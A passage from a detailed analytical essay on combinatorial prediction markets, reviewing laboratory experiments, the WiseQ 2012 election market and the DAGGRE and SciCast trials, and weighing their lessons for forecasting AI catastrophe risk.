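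Sun and colleagues say that market scoring rules avoid the impossibility results because those results concern beliefs combined all at once, whereas traders act in turn and can learn from the current price. A market does spare the organiser from choosing how to weight each person, but trades can still create dependencies that the diagram leaves out. Pennock and Xia showed that every LMSR trade has the same effect as a logarithmic opinion pool of the old prices and a distribution representing the trader's bet, which is why the bet on the disaster connected the two safeguards. Chen, Goel and Pennock noticed the effect in their tournament market, where permitted bets could make separate first-round games dependent in the market's prices, although nobody would think the games were connected.

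A network built by a crowd may therefore need more links than any one of its builders believes in. If the experts also disagree about the diagram, the logarithmic pool generally needs every link from every expert's network, links between variables that share a child in any of those networks, and any shortcuts that the junction tree requires. The combined diagram may have too many links to compute with, even if each expert's own diagram is sparse enough. The organiser would then have to leave out some links that at least one expert considers real, or accept approximate prices.

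## Laboratory and simulation tests

In a laboratory, experimenters choose the true probabilities and decide what information each participant sees. They can therefore calculate the best forecast the group could have made and measure how far the market's forecast fell short of it. Nobody can do this for a single real question, because if an event forecast at 10% does not happen, that does not establish whether 10% was the right forecast.

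### Six traders and 255 prices

Some of the earliest tests of combinatorial markets were preparation for a US government project. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hired the company Net Exchange to build a market on political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East. In *The Policy Analysis Market* (2003), Polk, Hanson and colleagues explained why the market needed conditional bets. A specialist on Jordan might know how the monarchy would fare if Iraqi resistance to US forces lasted a long time, without knowing whether it would. They thought this kind of knowledge was so scattered that even 10,000 traders would make a thin market.

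*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) describes two settings. In both, every variable had two possible values, few variables were correlated, and the participants had different information. The smaller setting had three participants and three variables. The larger had six participants and eight variables, which gives 256 combinations. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, the six participants had to settle 255 of them, or about 43 each.

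They compared several ways of producing a forecast:

- simple markets, which took bets on one variable at a time
- a combinatorial call market, which collected orders on single variables and combinations and then matched them all at once
- a combinatorial market maker
- individuals who worked alone and earned a reward from a scoring rule
- two methods of merging those individuals' reports into a group forecast.

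The merged reports are an important comparison. If they are as accurate as a market, the trading has added nothing.

Polk and colleagues described what appear to be the same tests, run with students at the California Institute of Technology. They reported that both combinatorial mechanisms did better than the simple markets but gave no figures for the gap. Hanson later wrote in the Overcoming Bias post *At Loooooong Last* that the market maker was the most accurate in the larger setting, where the six traders had only minutes to set all 255 prices. The call market's record is less clear, since Ledyard reported elsewhere that it brought no gain with eight variables.

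Net Exchange chose the market maker, partly because it works with any number of traders. The product's designers ran these tests shortly before its planned launch. DARPA shut the project down in August 2003, a month before trading was due to start, so the market maker was never tested with real Middle East specialists.

The meaning of a win for combinatorial markets also depends on which forecasts the experimenters score. In the earlier example of a race between AI developers, a flat market could price a dangerous deployment and a failed shutdown perfectly, but multiplying those prices would still give 25% for the two together instead of the correct 34%. If the experimenters score combinations, the flat market loses however good its traders are. That is a fair test for people who study routes to catastrophe, since they want to know about combinations, but it doesn't show that links improve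 forecasts for single events.

In 2008, Hanson wrote that for "millions of numbers or less", laboratory experiments had "confirmed feasibility and accuracy". About twenty yes-or-no questions have a million possible combinations of answers, but the larger test had only eight questions. The computing may well be easy with twenty, but the experiment doesn't show whether six people, or sixty, would give sensible values to a million combinations.

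### A harder test with three traders

Ledyard also worked on a second set of experiments at Caltech, which had much less encouraging results. In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008) gave groups of three inexperienced undergraduates an easy task and a hard one.

In the easy task, the experimenters picked one of two coins at random. The first lands heads 20% of the time and the second 40%. Each student privately saw between two and four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. Suppose each of three students saw three tails. Each student alone should be 70% sure that it is the first coin, but someone who saw all nine tails should be 93% sure. A good mechanism would get the group to 93% without the students showing each other their flips.

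The hard task used three coins, two of them correlated, and nobody knew which coin was which. Each student saw three, five or seven flips of the whole set. The group then had to give probabilities for all eight combinations of heads and tails.

The groups used four methods. In a double auction, traders posted offers to buy and sell contracts on each outcome. In a pari-mutuel, as at a racetrack, those who had bet on the correct outcome shared the pot. The third method was Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The fourth was an iterated poll, in which each student reported a full set of probabilities five times, seeing the group's average between reports. Everyone in the poll received the same payment, based on the accuracy of the final average.

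Healy and colleagues measured error as the straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the group's probabilities and those of someone who had seen all the flips. They also counted how often each group beat the forecast of someone who knew how the coins worked but had seen no flips.

| Method | Average error, easy task | Average error, hard task | Hard rounds in which the group beat the no-flips forecast |
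|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.30 | 0.61 | 4% |
| Market scoring rule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 25% |
| Iterated poll | 0.27 | 0.42 | 31% |

The double auction had the lowest average error on the easy task and the highest on the hard one. The market scoring rule had the highest error on the easy task and the second lowest on the hard one. On the hard task it clearly beat the double auction (p = 0.002), but its difference from the poll could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The journal version, *Prediction Markets* (2010), also reports that the poll outperformed the double auction when information was complex.

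All four methods did badly in absolute terms, and a sponsor would have been better off ignoring their forecasts. On the hard task, the no-flips forecast is never more than about 0.14 from the right answer, and giving all eight outcomes the same probability is never more than about 0.27 away. The market scoring rule started from those equal probabilities and ended with an average error of 0.53, so trading at least roughly doubled the error.

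Each method had only 32 rounds per task, and these came from four groups of three people playing eight rounds each. With four groups per method, no standard rank test could give a p-value as low as 0.002, so the tests must have treated rounds by the same group as independent, even though one confused student could spoil all eight. The ranking is therefore less certain than the p-values suggest, but the methods still did poorly against a forecast that used no flips.

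### Why the groups did badly

Traders in the double auction made 5 trades a minute on the easy task but only 2.6 on the hard one, even though the hard task had more contracts. In the hard task, the two most traded of the eight contracts accounted for 46% of the trades and the two least traded for 8%.

Participants also missed easy profits. The chance of three tails was 32% and the chance of three heads about 5%, however the three coins were arranged. No flip could change either number, and a student could work out both from the rules. Yet in every round of the hard task, under every method, the group ended with probabilities that no set of flips could have justified. The double auction's prices for these two outcomes were the furthest off.

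Some students seem to have misled the others on purpose, by first moving the forecast away from the right answer and then back towards it. Healy and colleagues counted 14 who did this in the double auction, 12 in the pari-mutuel, 5 under the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll. Poll participants had no reason to do it, since they all earned the same. Differences in subsidy may also have affected the results. The experimenters subsidised the poll and the market scoring rule, at about 35 cents per student per round on the hard task, while traders in the other two could win only what somebody else lost. In the pari-mutuel, nobody bet in 9 of the 32 rounds on the hard task.

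Under the market scoring rule, the last trader sets the forecast. The poll averages the reports, which limits the damage one person can do. On the hard task, the poll's last report was worse than average in 21 rounds, but its group forecast was worse than average in only 8. A live market gives other traders more time to reverse a bad edit, but that may not help much on a question that only two or three people follow.

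The students' failure with the fixed probabilities is the most informative of these results for AI risk. They had to adjust eight raw numbers without a diagram showing how the coins were related. A market built on a Bayesian network could have started with three tails at 32%, leaving students to bet only on which coin was which. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the network-based markets that came later, though it supports them in one way, by showing how badly people do without a network's help. But the designers of such a network would have needed to know how the coins worked, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

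*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), a randomised comparison with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, also found an LMSR market more accurate than a double auction. This supports using automated market makers, but not combinatorial markets in particular. Markets can also pool private information poorly in simple tasks. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* cites several laboratory studies that found substantial mispricing in markets with just one asset.

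### Simulated traders

Researchers connected with the live DAGGRE market returned to the subject in the 2010s. Powell, Hanson and colleagues published *Combinatorial Prediction Markets: An Experimental Study* in 2013, and in 2015 Olson, Laskey and Twardy compared the accuracy of flat, combinatorial and "penalized" markets in simulations.

Simulations allow thousands of repetitions, which no laboratory could afford with real people. But the programmer must decide what the traders know, and that choice can determine the result. A combinatorial market has an obvious advantage if the simulated traders know the correct links between events, but it can lose that advantage if they are wrong about those links.

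The race example shows roughly how accurate a link has to be. In the combinatorial market, the chance of deployment was 80% with a race and 20% without one, so when the probability of a race rose from 50% to 90%, the deployment forecast rose from 50% to 74%. Suppose the true figures are 65% and 35%. The correct new forecast is then 62%, so the combinatorial market is off by 12 points, and so is a flat market still at 50%. In this case, the combinatorial market is more accurate than the flat one if the true link is more than half as strong as the market's estimate, and less accurate if the link is weaker than that.

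A single link with the right sign can meet that standard fairly easily, but a chain of links has more difficulty because the errors multiply. If each of three successive links is really 70% as strong as the market estimates, the first event's effect on the last is only about 34% as strong as estimated (0.7³), and the flat market does better.

### From coins to AI risk

The laboratory groups were about the right size, since only three to six people may have anything to contribute on a narrow question, such as whether a certain safeguard would withstand a certain capability. These people would know far more about their subject than the students did and could take weeks over a forecast, so they might avoid some of the students' mistakes. But they would lack the students' main advantage of working under fixed rules that the experimenters had explained.

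The flat markets in these tests may also differ from real ones, where a trader who sees a price move in one market can act as an intermediary by trading on that information in another. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, wrote that it was unknown whether separate markets can pool information when differently informed traders trade in different ones. If intermediaries can make this happen, part of the case for a combinatorial market disappears, at least for questions that attract enough of them.

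The experiment differs most from AI forecasting in how information is divided. Each student saw private flips, which together contained all the relevant information about the coin. People who forecast AI mostly read the same papers and see the same test results, but disagree about what these mean. If the three students in the easy task had all seen the same three tails, the right answer for the group would have been 70%, the same as for each student alone. A mechanism that produced 93% would have counted the same evidence three times. In the experiment, 93% was correct only because the experimenters gave each student different flips.

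## The 2012 US election market

Four Microsoft researchers ran WiseQ, a public combinatorial market that took play-money bets on the US elections from September 16, 2012 until polling day, November 6. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues described the results in 2013 in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. Barack Obama, a Democrat, was seeking a second term as president against the Republican Mitt Romney. The presidency depends on separate state races, each worth a fixed number of electoral votes, and many states were also electing senators and governors.

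Each user received 1,400 points, which had no value outside the game. A menu offered 23 kinds of prediction, covering single races, electoral vote totals, monthly job figures and combinations of these. Users could bet, for example, that Romney would win Ohio but lose the election, or that one party would win an unbroken path of neighbouring states from Canada to Mexico. In his lecture slides *Prediction Markets*, co-designer David Pennock counts 54 separate contests for electoral votes, which gives about 18 quadrillion possible results.

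WiseQ sold bets on combinations of outcomes rather than called-off bets, but dividing the price of a combination by the price of the condition gives a conditional forecast. On October 4, the morning after the first presidential debate, WiseQ's prices implied that Romney had a 17% chance of winning the presidency, and a 41% chance if he won Ohio.

### Prices tied together by constraints

WiseQ ran a small LMSR market for each question instead of storing a joint distribution. It treated a pair of states as a separate question with four possible answers, and used linear constraints to keep the markets consistent.

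Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans have a 50% chance in Florida and 45% in Ohio. In the market on both states together, they have a 40% chance of winning both, 10% of winning only Florida, 5% of winning only Ohio and 45% of winning neither. These prices are consistent, since 40% + 10% = 50% and 40% + 5% = 45%. A trader then raises the Florida price to 60%.

1. The Florida market now shows 60%, while the pair market still implies 50%.
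2. The program sells Republican shares in the Florida market and buys the equivalent in the pair market, which brings the two prices together.
3. These purchases also raise the chance of a Republican win in Ohio that the pair market implies, so the program makes similar trades between the pair market and the Ohio market.
4. If all three markets have the same b, the prices settle at about 54% for Florida and 47% for Ohio.

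A full joint distribution would have kept Florida at 60% and raised Ohio to 52%. The constraints passed only part of the trader's information to other prices and reversed most of the trader's change to Florida. That reversal corrects the price if the trader went too far, but it discards good information if the trader was right.

The program eventually created 20,983 constraints on 17,222 prices, but some contradictions could remain. Suppose three states are each at 50%, and for each pair the market gives an 80% chance that the two states go to different parties. Each pair's price is consistent with the prices of its two states, but the three pair prices are impossible together. At least two of the three states must go to the same party, so at most two pairs can differ, and the three chances can't add up to more than 200%. Constraints that only compare pairs with single states would miss this.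 For electoral vote totals, the constraints matched the average and the spread implied by the state races but not the full shape of the distribution.

In *Combo Markets, Live!*, an Overcoming Bias post announcing a rival market, Hanson called the inconsistencies in WiseQ and similar markets "often big" but gave no measurements. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, later measured the effect of such inconsistencies by replaying about 64,000 bets from Yahoo's 2010 basketball market. They compared linear constraints with a slower program that also removed the inconsistencies those constraints missed. The slower program could finish within their 30-minute limit only after 45 of the tournament's 63 games were over. From then on, it improved the average log score by a median of 38% across the market's questions, and 9% across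 the bets that people had made.

### Half the bets had one buyer

Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 made at least one trade. They made 3,137 trades in all, and half of them made four purchases or fewer.

| Kind of bet | Users | Trades per user |
|---|---|---|
| Single presidential outcomes | 413 | 3.87 |
| Single Senate and House outcomes | 176 | 3.12 |
| Presidential combinations | 150 | 3.12 |
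| Electoral vote totals | 63 | 1.79 |
| Governors | 47 | 1.49 |
| Economic figures | 37 | 1.54 |
| Combinations involving Senate, governor and presidential races | 12 | 1.50 |

The 150 users who bet on presidential combinations show that ordinary people will use such a system if the menu is simple enough. But they mostly chose combinations of the closest states, and bet far less on combinations than on single outcomes. Users bet about 43,700 points on who would win the presidency, and 1,900 on the most popular combination, a Democratic win in both Virginia and Wisconsin. Only 12 people bet on combinations that included other kinds of race. This is a poor sign for a risk network, where many important links join different subjects, such as a technical failure and a government's response.

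Users bought 514 distinct bets, 261 of which had only one buyer. On an exchange, each of those buyers would have had to wait for someone to take the other side of the bet, while WiseQ's automated market maker could sell all 261 bets immediately. The figure may slightly overstate the problem, because some of the 261 bets could have been exact opposites of each other, which an exchange could have matched.

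However, about half of WiseQ's bets had only one buyer, so nobody else checked those forecasts. The price of each reflected that buyer's purchase, the starting price and any changes the constraints carried over from related markets.

### Accuracy on single races

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ with PredictWise, a website that combined polls, prices from the betting markets Betfair and Intrade, and a statistical model based on factors such as the economy and past results. They scored both every four hours on 51 presidential races (the states and Washington, DC) and 33 Senate races. WiseQ was more accurate for most of the period on the presidential races and slightly less accurate on the Senate races. Both underestimated likely winners, as candidates given a 70% to 90% chance won more often than predicted. WiseQ was better calibrated on closer races.

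This is a good result for a few hundred people playing for points, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from 84 races. The presidential races all took place on one day between the same two candidates, so an error in the national polls would have affected most of them at once. WiseQ's users could also see PredictWise's forecasts in real time and trade on any difference, which made it easier to match or slightly beat them.

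How markets compare with other methods also depends on how far away the event is. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) compared a prediction market with a statistical model over the seven months before the 2020 presidential election. The market was more accurate months ahead, the model was more accurate near the end, and a simple average of the two was more accurate overall than either. WiseQ opened only seven weeks before the 2012 election, so its results can't show how a combinatorial market performs at longer range.

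### Accuracy on pairs of states

The 51 presidential races make 1,275 pairs, each with four possible results. PredictWise gave no forecasts for pairs, so Dudík and colleagues used two rules of thumb to derive them from its single-race forecasts.

The independence heuristic multiplies the two probabilities, treating the states as independent. The ranking heuristic lists the states from Obama's most likely win to his least likely, and assumes that he wins a state only if he wins every state above it. Suppose Obama has a 55% chance in state X and a 40% chance in state Y. The ranking heuristic rules out his winning Y without X, so his chance of winning both is 40%, the same as his chance of winning Y.

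| Result | Independence | Ranking | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama wins both | 22% | 40% | 31% |
| Obama wins only X | 33% | 15% | 24% |
| Obama wins only Y | 18% | 0% | 9% |
| Obama wins neither | 27% | 45% | 36% |

Ranking was consistently more accurate than independence, as expected when national swings move many states together. WiseQ was more accurate than both, by a wider margin than on single races.

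It is unclear how much of this margin came from the traders. When a user first asked about a pair of states, WiseQ set the starting price with a formula that blended independence with the strongest possible correlation. The last column of the table shows what that formula gives with equal weights. WiseQ's forecasts for pairs therefore started between two crude extremes, which alone could have made them more accurate than either. A fairer test would compare the final prices for pairs with what the starting formula alone would give after updating for news about single states.

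Another alternative is a statistical model that simulates the whole election, but these models also had weaknesses. In a comment under *Intrade to the 57th power*, a 2012 post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman recalled working with Nate Silver on election forecasts a few years earlier. Gelman had found that the correlation between any two states was close to constant, and was not generally higher for states that were closer to each other. He thought that fixing this was probably not worth Silver's effort, but that Silver could use a game like WiseQ to find subtle problems in his forecasts. The builder of an AI risk network could likewise pay traders in a combinatorial market to find links that look wrong, without expecting them to supply the whole model.

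The election left many conditional forecasts untested. On October 4, the market gave Romney a 32% chance of winning the presidency if he won Florida and 31% if he won Virginia. He lost Ohio, Florida and Virginia, so the results can't show whether these forecasts, or the 41% forecast for Ohio, were accurate.

### How far a trade should move the price

To find the best value of b, Dudík and colleagues replayed WiseQ's trades through markets with other settings. They knew what each user had paid but not the highest price the user would have accepted, so they drew that maximum at random between the average price paid and 100%. For a user who paid 30 points for 50 shares, the range was 60% to 100%. A simulated trader then bought until the price reached the maximum or the 30 points ran out. The researchers turned each sale into a purchase of the opposite bet and ran the whole sequence five times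 with different random draws.

The best b was about 3,000 for presidential outcomes and about 20 for Senate, House and governor races. WiseQ had used a single value for all of these, starting at 1,000 and falling to 500 and then 350. Spending 20 points on an event priced at 50% moves the price to 82% if b is 20, 52% if b is 500, and 50.3% if b is 3,000.

Dudík and colleagues attribute the low figure for the less popular races to lower activity, since each trade has to move prices further when there are few of them. Starting prices also matter. WiseQ's presidential prices were already very accurate when the game opened, and even the best b improved on them only a little. The starting prices for the other races were less accurate, and trading improved them substantially. On the bets that users made, the real market improved on its starting prices by about half as much as the best replay did.

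The replays have two weaknesses. Real people would have traded differently at different prices. The random draws also give buyers of unlikely bets implausibly strong beliefs, since someone who bought a long shot at 10% would on average be assigned a maximum price of 55%. That could make small values of b look worse than they are, because a small budget can push the price that far only when b is small.

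*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) helps explain why no single b suits every question. It presents a theoretical model of traders who dislike risk. If b is too large, they stop buying before the price reflects what they jointly believe. If b is too small, each trade swings the price and the market needs more trades to settle. To keep the gap between the price and the traders' joint belief constant, b should rise in proportion to the money they are willing to spend.

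This limits how far a sponsor can raise b to reward forecasts on the later steps of a chain like Carlsmith's. If only a few people with small budgets trade on a step, a large b would leave its price near the starting value. An organiser of an AI market also couldn't use WiseQ's method to find the best b until the outcomes were known.

### Did the links help?

The replays also compared constrained markets with independent ones, in which a trade on one question did not affect the others. When b was set to its best value for each market, the constrained market had the better log score on presidential, Senate, House and governor questions, and on the bets users had made. The gain was especially clear for combination bets on how many races each party would win.

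On the quadratic score (the Brier score with its sign reversed), the constrained market was clearly better only for Senate, House and governor questions. It had no advantage on users' bets, and independent markets seemed slightly better on presidential questions. This did not surprise Dudík and colleagues, because they had designed the market maker around the log score.

The log and quadratic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecast of 5% scores 1.6 points better than a forecast of 1% on the log score, but only 0.08 better on the quadratic score. Part of the constrained market's advantage may therefore come from correcting extreme prices rather than improving ordinary forecasts. Such corrections would still be valuable for forecasts of rare catastrophes.

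An earlier test had favoured constraints on both scores. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock) turned more than 300,000 survey forecasts about the 2008 election into simulated trades, and the constrained market beat independent markets at all but the smallest trading budgets. With ten states, few enough to store every combination of outcomes, it also had the best quadratic score and was competitive with a full LMSR market on the log score. The paper explains that the constraints corrected prices that simulated traders had pushed too far, while the other markets had to wait for a later trader to correct them.

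In a less encouraging theoretical analysis, Dudík, Rogers and colleagues found that keeping prices consistent saves at most about half the trades needed for a given accuracy, and can even increase the number needed. But they assumed that each trader has consistent beliefs about every outcome. They cite laboratory evidence that links may help more when traders know about only some of the events, as is usual with AI.

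### What the best users did

Dudík and colleagues divided users into four equal groups by return, meaning profit as a share of the points spent. The group with the highest returns put a larger share of its points into Senate, House and governor races than the other groups, and spread its points more evenly across kinds of bet. The top two groups also spent somewhat more on combinations than the bottom two, though this pattern was weaker.

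The first finding offers some support for relying on specialists. Starting prices were least accurate in the less-followed races, so knowledgeable traders could earn the most there, and people who bet on those races tended to profit. Dudík and colleagues see it as an advantage of markets that people with valuable information choose to take part where they can use it, without anyone having to identify them in advance.

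The second finding suggests the opposite, because the most successful users bet on several kinds of race, whereas a narrow specialist would have bet on only one. They look more like well-informed generalists who searched the market for mistakes. Finding those mistakes may not have taken much special knowledge, since PredictWise published forecasts for the same Senate races and a user could have profited by comparing the two websites. Average daily profits fell to about zero by October 10, perhaps because the easy corrections had run out in under four weeks.

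Neither finding is conclusive, because the researchers measured what people bought and earned, not what they knew. Active users may also have done better for some other reason and covered more categories because they made more bets. For an AI market, the results suggest letting people trade anywhere in the network instead of assigning each expert to a section. They don't show that generalists could correct a forecast that has no public comparison.

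### Easier than AI risk

WiseQ's users learned the results within 51 days. The *Prediction Markets* slides list the end of the world among the events for which prediction markets do not work, and even the earlier steps in Carlsmith's argument could take decades to settle.

Forecasters also had many past elections to learn from. *Combining forecasts for elections* (Rothschild, 2015) calibrated the method behind PredictWise on 202 races from four election cycles. *Fundamental Models for Forecasting Elections* (Hummel and Rothschild) describes the statistical model that fed into that method, which used state results for presidential elections going back to 1972. Records like these make good starting prices possible, and WiseQ's traders had little room to improve on them in the presidential races. An AI market would have to start from experts' guesses, which traders would have more room to improve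 on, though with less evidence to help them.

The links between outcomes were also easier to specify, because the rules of US elections fix how 51 presidential races combine into a national result. The designers could therefore write many of the constraints without estimating anything. No such rule connects an AI capability with a catastrophe, so whoever set the starting price or bet on the pair would have to estimate the strength of that link.

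## The DAGGRE and SciCast markets, 2011 to 2015

A team at George Mason University that included Robin Hanson ran the two largest trials of combinatorial markets. DAGGRE (from "Decomposition-Based Aggregation") took forecasts on world events from October 2011 to May 2013. SciCast opened in November 2013 and took forecasts on science and technology until 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for both.

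SciCast stored its prices in a Bayesian network rather than using constraints as WiseQ did, and so did DAGGRE once it had links between its questions. Both markets also resemble a market on AI risk more closely than WiseQ does, because someone had to estimate the links.

### DAGGRE's first year

DAGGRE was one of five teams in an IARPA forecasting tournament. A rival team that polled its forecasters won. Laskey and colleagues say that DAGGRE had about 100 questions open at a time, most due to be settled within one to twelve months. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast over 20 months, but on an average day only about 20 people took part, making about 80 forecasts in total.

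DAGGRE was a flat market, with no links, for its first twelve months. Berea, Maxwell and Twardy (2012), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, report that in its first year the market "substantially beat" a baseline that averaged people's forecasts. The links can't explain that result, because the team didn't add them until October 2012.

The team divided $3,000 a month in gift cards among users in proportion to how active they were. At 80 forecasts a day, that was about $1.25 per forecast. Accuracy earned points and a place on a leaderboard, but no money. When Hanson described the scheme on Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that people could bet only on easy questions, since they had no incentive to beat the market.

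### Assume, then edit

The combinatorial version let traders do two things with any forecast on the site. They could edit it, or they could assume an answer, after which every other forecast changed to its value given that assumption. Hanson's example was the war in Syria. With invented numbers, a conditional forecast went like this:

1. A trader finds the question of whether Syria will use chemical or biological weapons, which stands at 10%, and assumes that it will.
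2. The forecast that foreign armies will fight in Syria changes from 10.2% to 30%. (The market gives this an 8% chance if Syria does not use the weapons.)
3. The trader thinks 30% is too low and raises it to 50%.
4. The trader drops the assumption. The overall chance that foreign armies fight is now 12.2%, and the chance that Syria uses the weapons is still 10%.

If Syria never uses the weapons, the market cancels the bet.

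The design may help with the problem Yudkowsky described, that people revise their beliefs too little when they only imagine a surprise. If the links between questions are right, a trader who assumes a chemical attack can see how far the market's other forecasts should move.

DAGGRE restricted which forecasts traders could edit under a given set of assumptions, to keep the network's treewidth low. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the team was "far from a satisfactory solution" for letting users add and delete links. Traders could therefore change the probabilities in the network much more easily than the links.

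### Expert networks

While the market was still flat, DAGGRE's researchers also began building their own Bayesian networks around particular target questions. Berea and colleagues give the example of whether a country's leader will stay in power until a certain date. The leader could fall ill, lose an election or be overthrown. These causes are fairly independent, and different people know about each. The researchers would post each cause as a separate question, let traders forecast the ones they understood, and use the network to combine the answers into a forecast for the target question.

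They tested the method on the question of whether Greece would leave the European Union by June 1, 2012. In their network, Greece could withdraw or the other members could eject it. They assumed that ejection would require a unanimous vote, and estimated a 90% chance that the other members would vote for it if Germany did. From March 29, traders could forecast three of the network's five questions: whether Greece would leave, whether it would withdraw, and whether Germany would vote to eject it. Each time the market's forecasts changed, a program entered the prices of the supporting questions into the network and recalculated the chance of an exit. For example, if traders put the chance of Germany voting for ejection at 2%, the calculated chance of ejection would be 1.8%.

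Greece did not exit. From March 29 onwards, the market's forecast of an exit had an average Brier score of 0.002455, and the network's had 0.000032. DAGGRE didn't let traders set probabilities below 1%, so Berea and colleagues also scored the network with the same limit. Its score was then 0.000124, still much better than the market's.

The result is less impressive than the ratio suggests, because when an event doesn't happen, any method that gives lower probabilities scores better. The market had already fallen below 10% when the researchers added the supporting questions, and the market's score is the same as that of a constant 5% forecast. A constant 1% forecast, made without a network or any knowledge of Greece, would have scored 0.0001 and beaten the limited version of the network.

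The unrestricted network's score also looks too good. It corresponds to a steady forecast of about 0.6% for an exit. But Greece could not withdraw without exiting, so the chance of an exit can't be lower than the chance of a withdrawal. If the 1% minimum also applied to the withdrawal question, any consistent network that used the market's price for that question would have given an exit at least a 1% chance.

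The team then asked the same question with a deadline of April 1, 2013, and this time the network's estimate was more cautious than the traders'. Berea and colleagues suggested that the model might be flawed, that traders might have neglected the supporting questions, or that the traders' beliefs might be inconsistent, but they could not tell which. Someone who found such a gap in a network about AI catastrophe would face the same three possibilities and might wait decades to learn the outcome.

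Berea and colleagues also argued for networks on grounds that don't depend on the final score. People tend to revise their beliefs too slowly when new evidence arrives, but a network that already contains a judgment about what the evidence would mean can update at once. In the spring of 2012, for example, a different result in Greece's election could have made withdrawal much more likely, and they thought the model would have reflected this quickly. For unlikely events, they suggested, a change in the probability may matter more to a decision-maker than its exact level. This seems right for AI risk, where a move from 1% to 4% might be the most useful information a forecast could provide. Testing this would require scoring how early a warning comes, which the Greek case did not do.

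Students and members of the research team built most of the networks, so the trial says little about what experienced analysts would have produced.

### Automated traders

The team also ran programs that traded in DAGGRE alongside the human users. Some of the programs based their trades on forecasts from these Bayesian networks.

An automated trader gives a model less power over prices than a direct link does. With a direct link, a change to one price moves the other immediately. An automated trader has to spend points to move a price, and people who think its model is wrong can bet against it and profit if they are right. If the model is poor, the trader loses points and, with them, its ability to move prices. An AI market could run several automated traders on the same questions, each using a rival model of catastrophe. But a trader takes losses only when questions are settled, so one with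 a bad model of a distant event could keep its points for a long time.

### SciCast

In 2013, the DAGGRE team moved from forecasting world events to forecasting science and technology. *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the team as wanting to make better use of the market's combinatorial features. MIRI, which works on the risks of advanced AI, was interested because DAGGRE put numbers on forecasts and combined many people's judgments, a general approach MIRI had already named as a way to improve predictions about AI.

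Hanson wrote in *Announcing: SciCast* (2014) that SciCast had replaced DAGGRE. The team had rebuilt the software to handle ten times as many users and questions. SciCast had partnerships with two large scientific and engineering societies, AAAS and IEEE, and a thousand people had registered in advance. The team hoped to attract thousands of experts and have them write most of the questions, but at first SciCast's rules did not allow it to pay them.

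George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) explains the links with the example of honeybees and cherries. If forecasters had linked the two and then raised the forecast for honeybee deaths over the winter, SciCast would automatically lower its forecast for the cherry harvest. An entomologist could therefore improve the cherry forecast without knowing anything about the fruit trade.

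Laskey and colleagues' main example is a real network of 18 linked questions about ice and wildlife. Three questions were about the thickness, extent and volume of Arctic sea ice in September 2014. Others were about sardines, dolphins, sea lions and two invasive insects. The remaining nine all asked what the fourth edition of the *Global Biodiversity Outlook* would report on subjects such as water quality and threatened species.

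Some of these links are much easier to estimate than others. The volume of ice follows closely from its thickness and extent, so a forecaster could estimate that link from physics and past measurements. The only link between the ice questions and the other fifteen connected the extent of the ice to what the report would say about habitat trends. To estimate it, a forecaster had to predict how the report's writers would describe those trends. Questions about AI policy would often have this problem too, since organisers tend to replace a vague event with a question about what a named document will say.

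No cluster in the network had more than four questions, so computation was easy, but this simplicity left many pairs of questions without a direct link. For example, a forecaster could not use the network as it stood to predict the report's findings on water quality conditional on its findings on humanity's ecological footprint. In the final version of SciCast, the forecaster could add that link by making a large enough bet.

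### More people, spread more thinly

Charles Twardy, one of the researchers behind both markets, reported in his slides *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (2018) that about 10,000 SciCast participants entered 130,000 probabilities on 1,200 questions over 540 days.

| | DAGGRE | SciCast |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | World events | Science and technology |
| Questions open at a time | About 100 | Up to about 600 |
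| Participants in total | More than 3,000 | About 10,000 |
| Forecasts per day | About 80 | About 240 |

SciCast received three times as many forecasts a day as DAGGRE but had up to six times as many questions. With 600 questions open, each received a forecast every two or three days on average. Those 600 questions form 179,700 pairs, and more than a quarter of the pairs would have had no forecast even if every forecast in SciCast's history had been about a different pair. Most pairs don't need a link, but someone has to identify the ones that do.

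Participants made an average of 13 forecasts each, but the number probably varied widely from person to person. On a given day, fewer than 1% of the people who ever used DAGGRE were active. In slides from 2013, Hanson and colleagues put its monthly users at about 300, a tenth of the eventual total, and planned for 3,000 a month on SciCast. Neither market's published totals show what share of the forecasts came from the most active users.

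### Specialists and traders

IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, a summary of the programme that funded SciCast, describes a goal of involving 10,000 subject-matter experts in dozens of countries. The topics ranged from agriculture and chemistry to mathematics and space science, and Twardy told the university's news service that with so many questions there were "many niches".

The evidence on whether the specialists stayed in their niches is anecdotal. On a personal blog, Twardy later described two of the most successful users. In SciCast, a trader called "faber" made much of his money with a simple program that detected wild trades by new accounts and reversed half of each one. DAGGRE's top forecaster kept a spreadsheet of his best estimates, but moved the market only halfway towards them and then waited, in case other people knew something he didn't.

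Both methods depend on skill at trading, and faber's needs no scientific knowledge, yet the LMSR rewards it well. Suppose that b is 100 points, the right forecast is 50% and a newcomer moves it to 90%. A program that moves it back to 70% can expect to gain 42 points. A chemist who correctly moves another question from 50% to 55% can expect to gain half a point. The program earns over 80 times as much, although the chemist gave the market new information.

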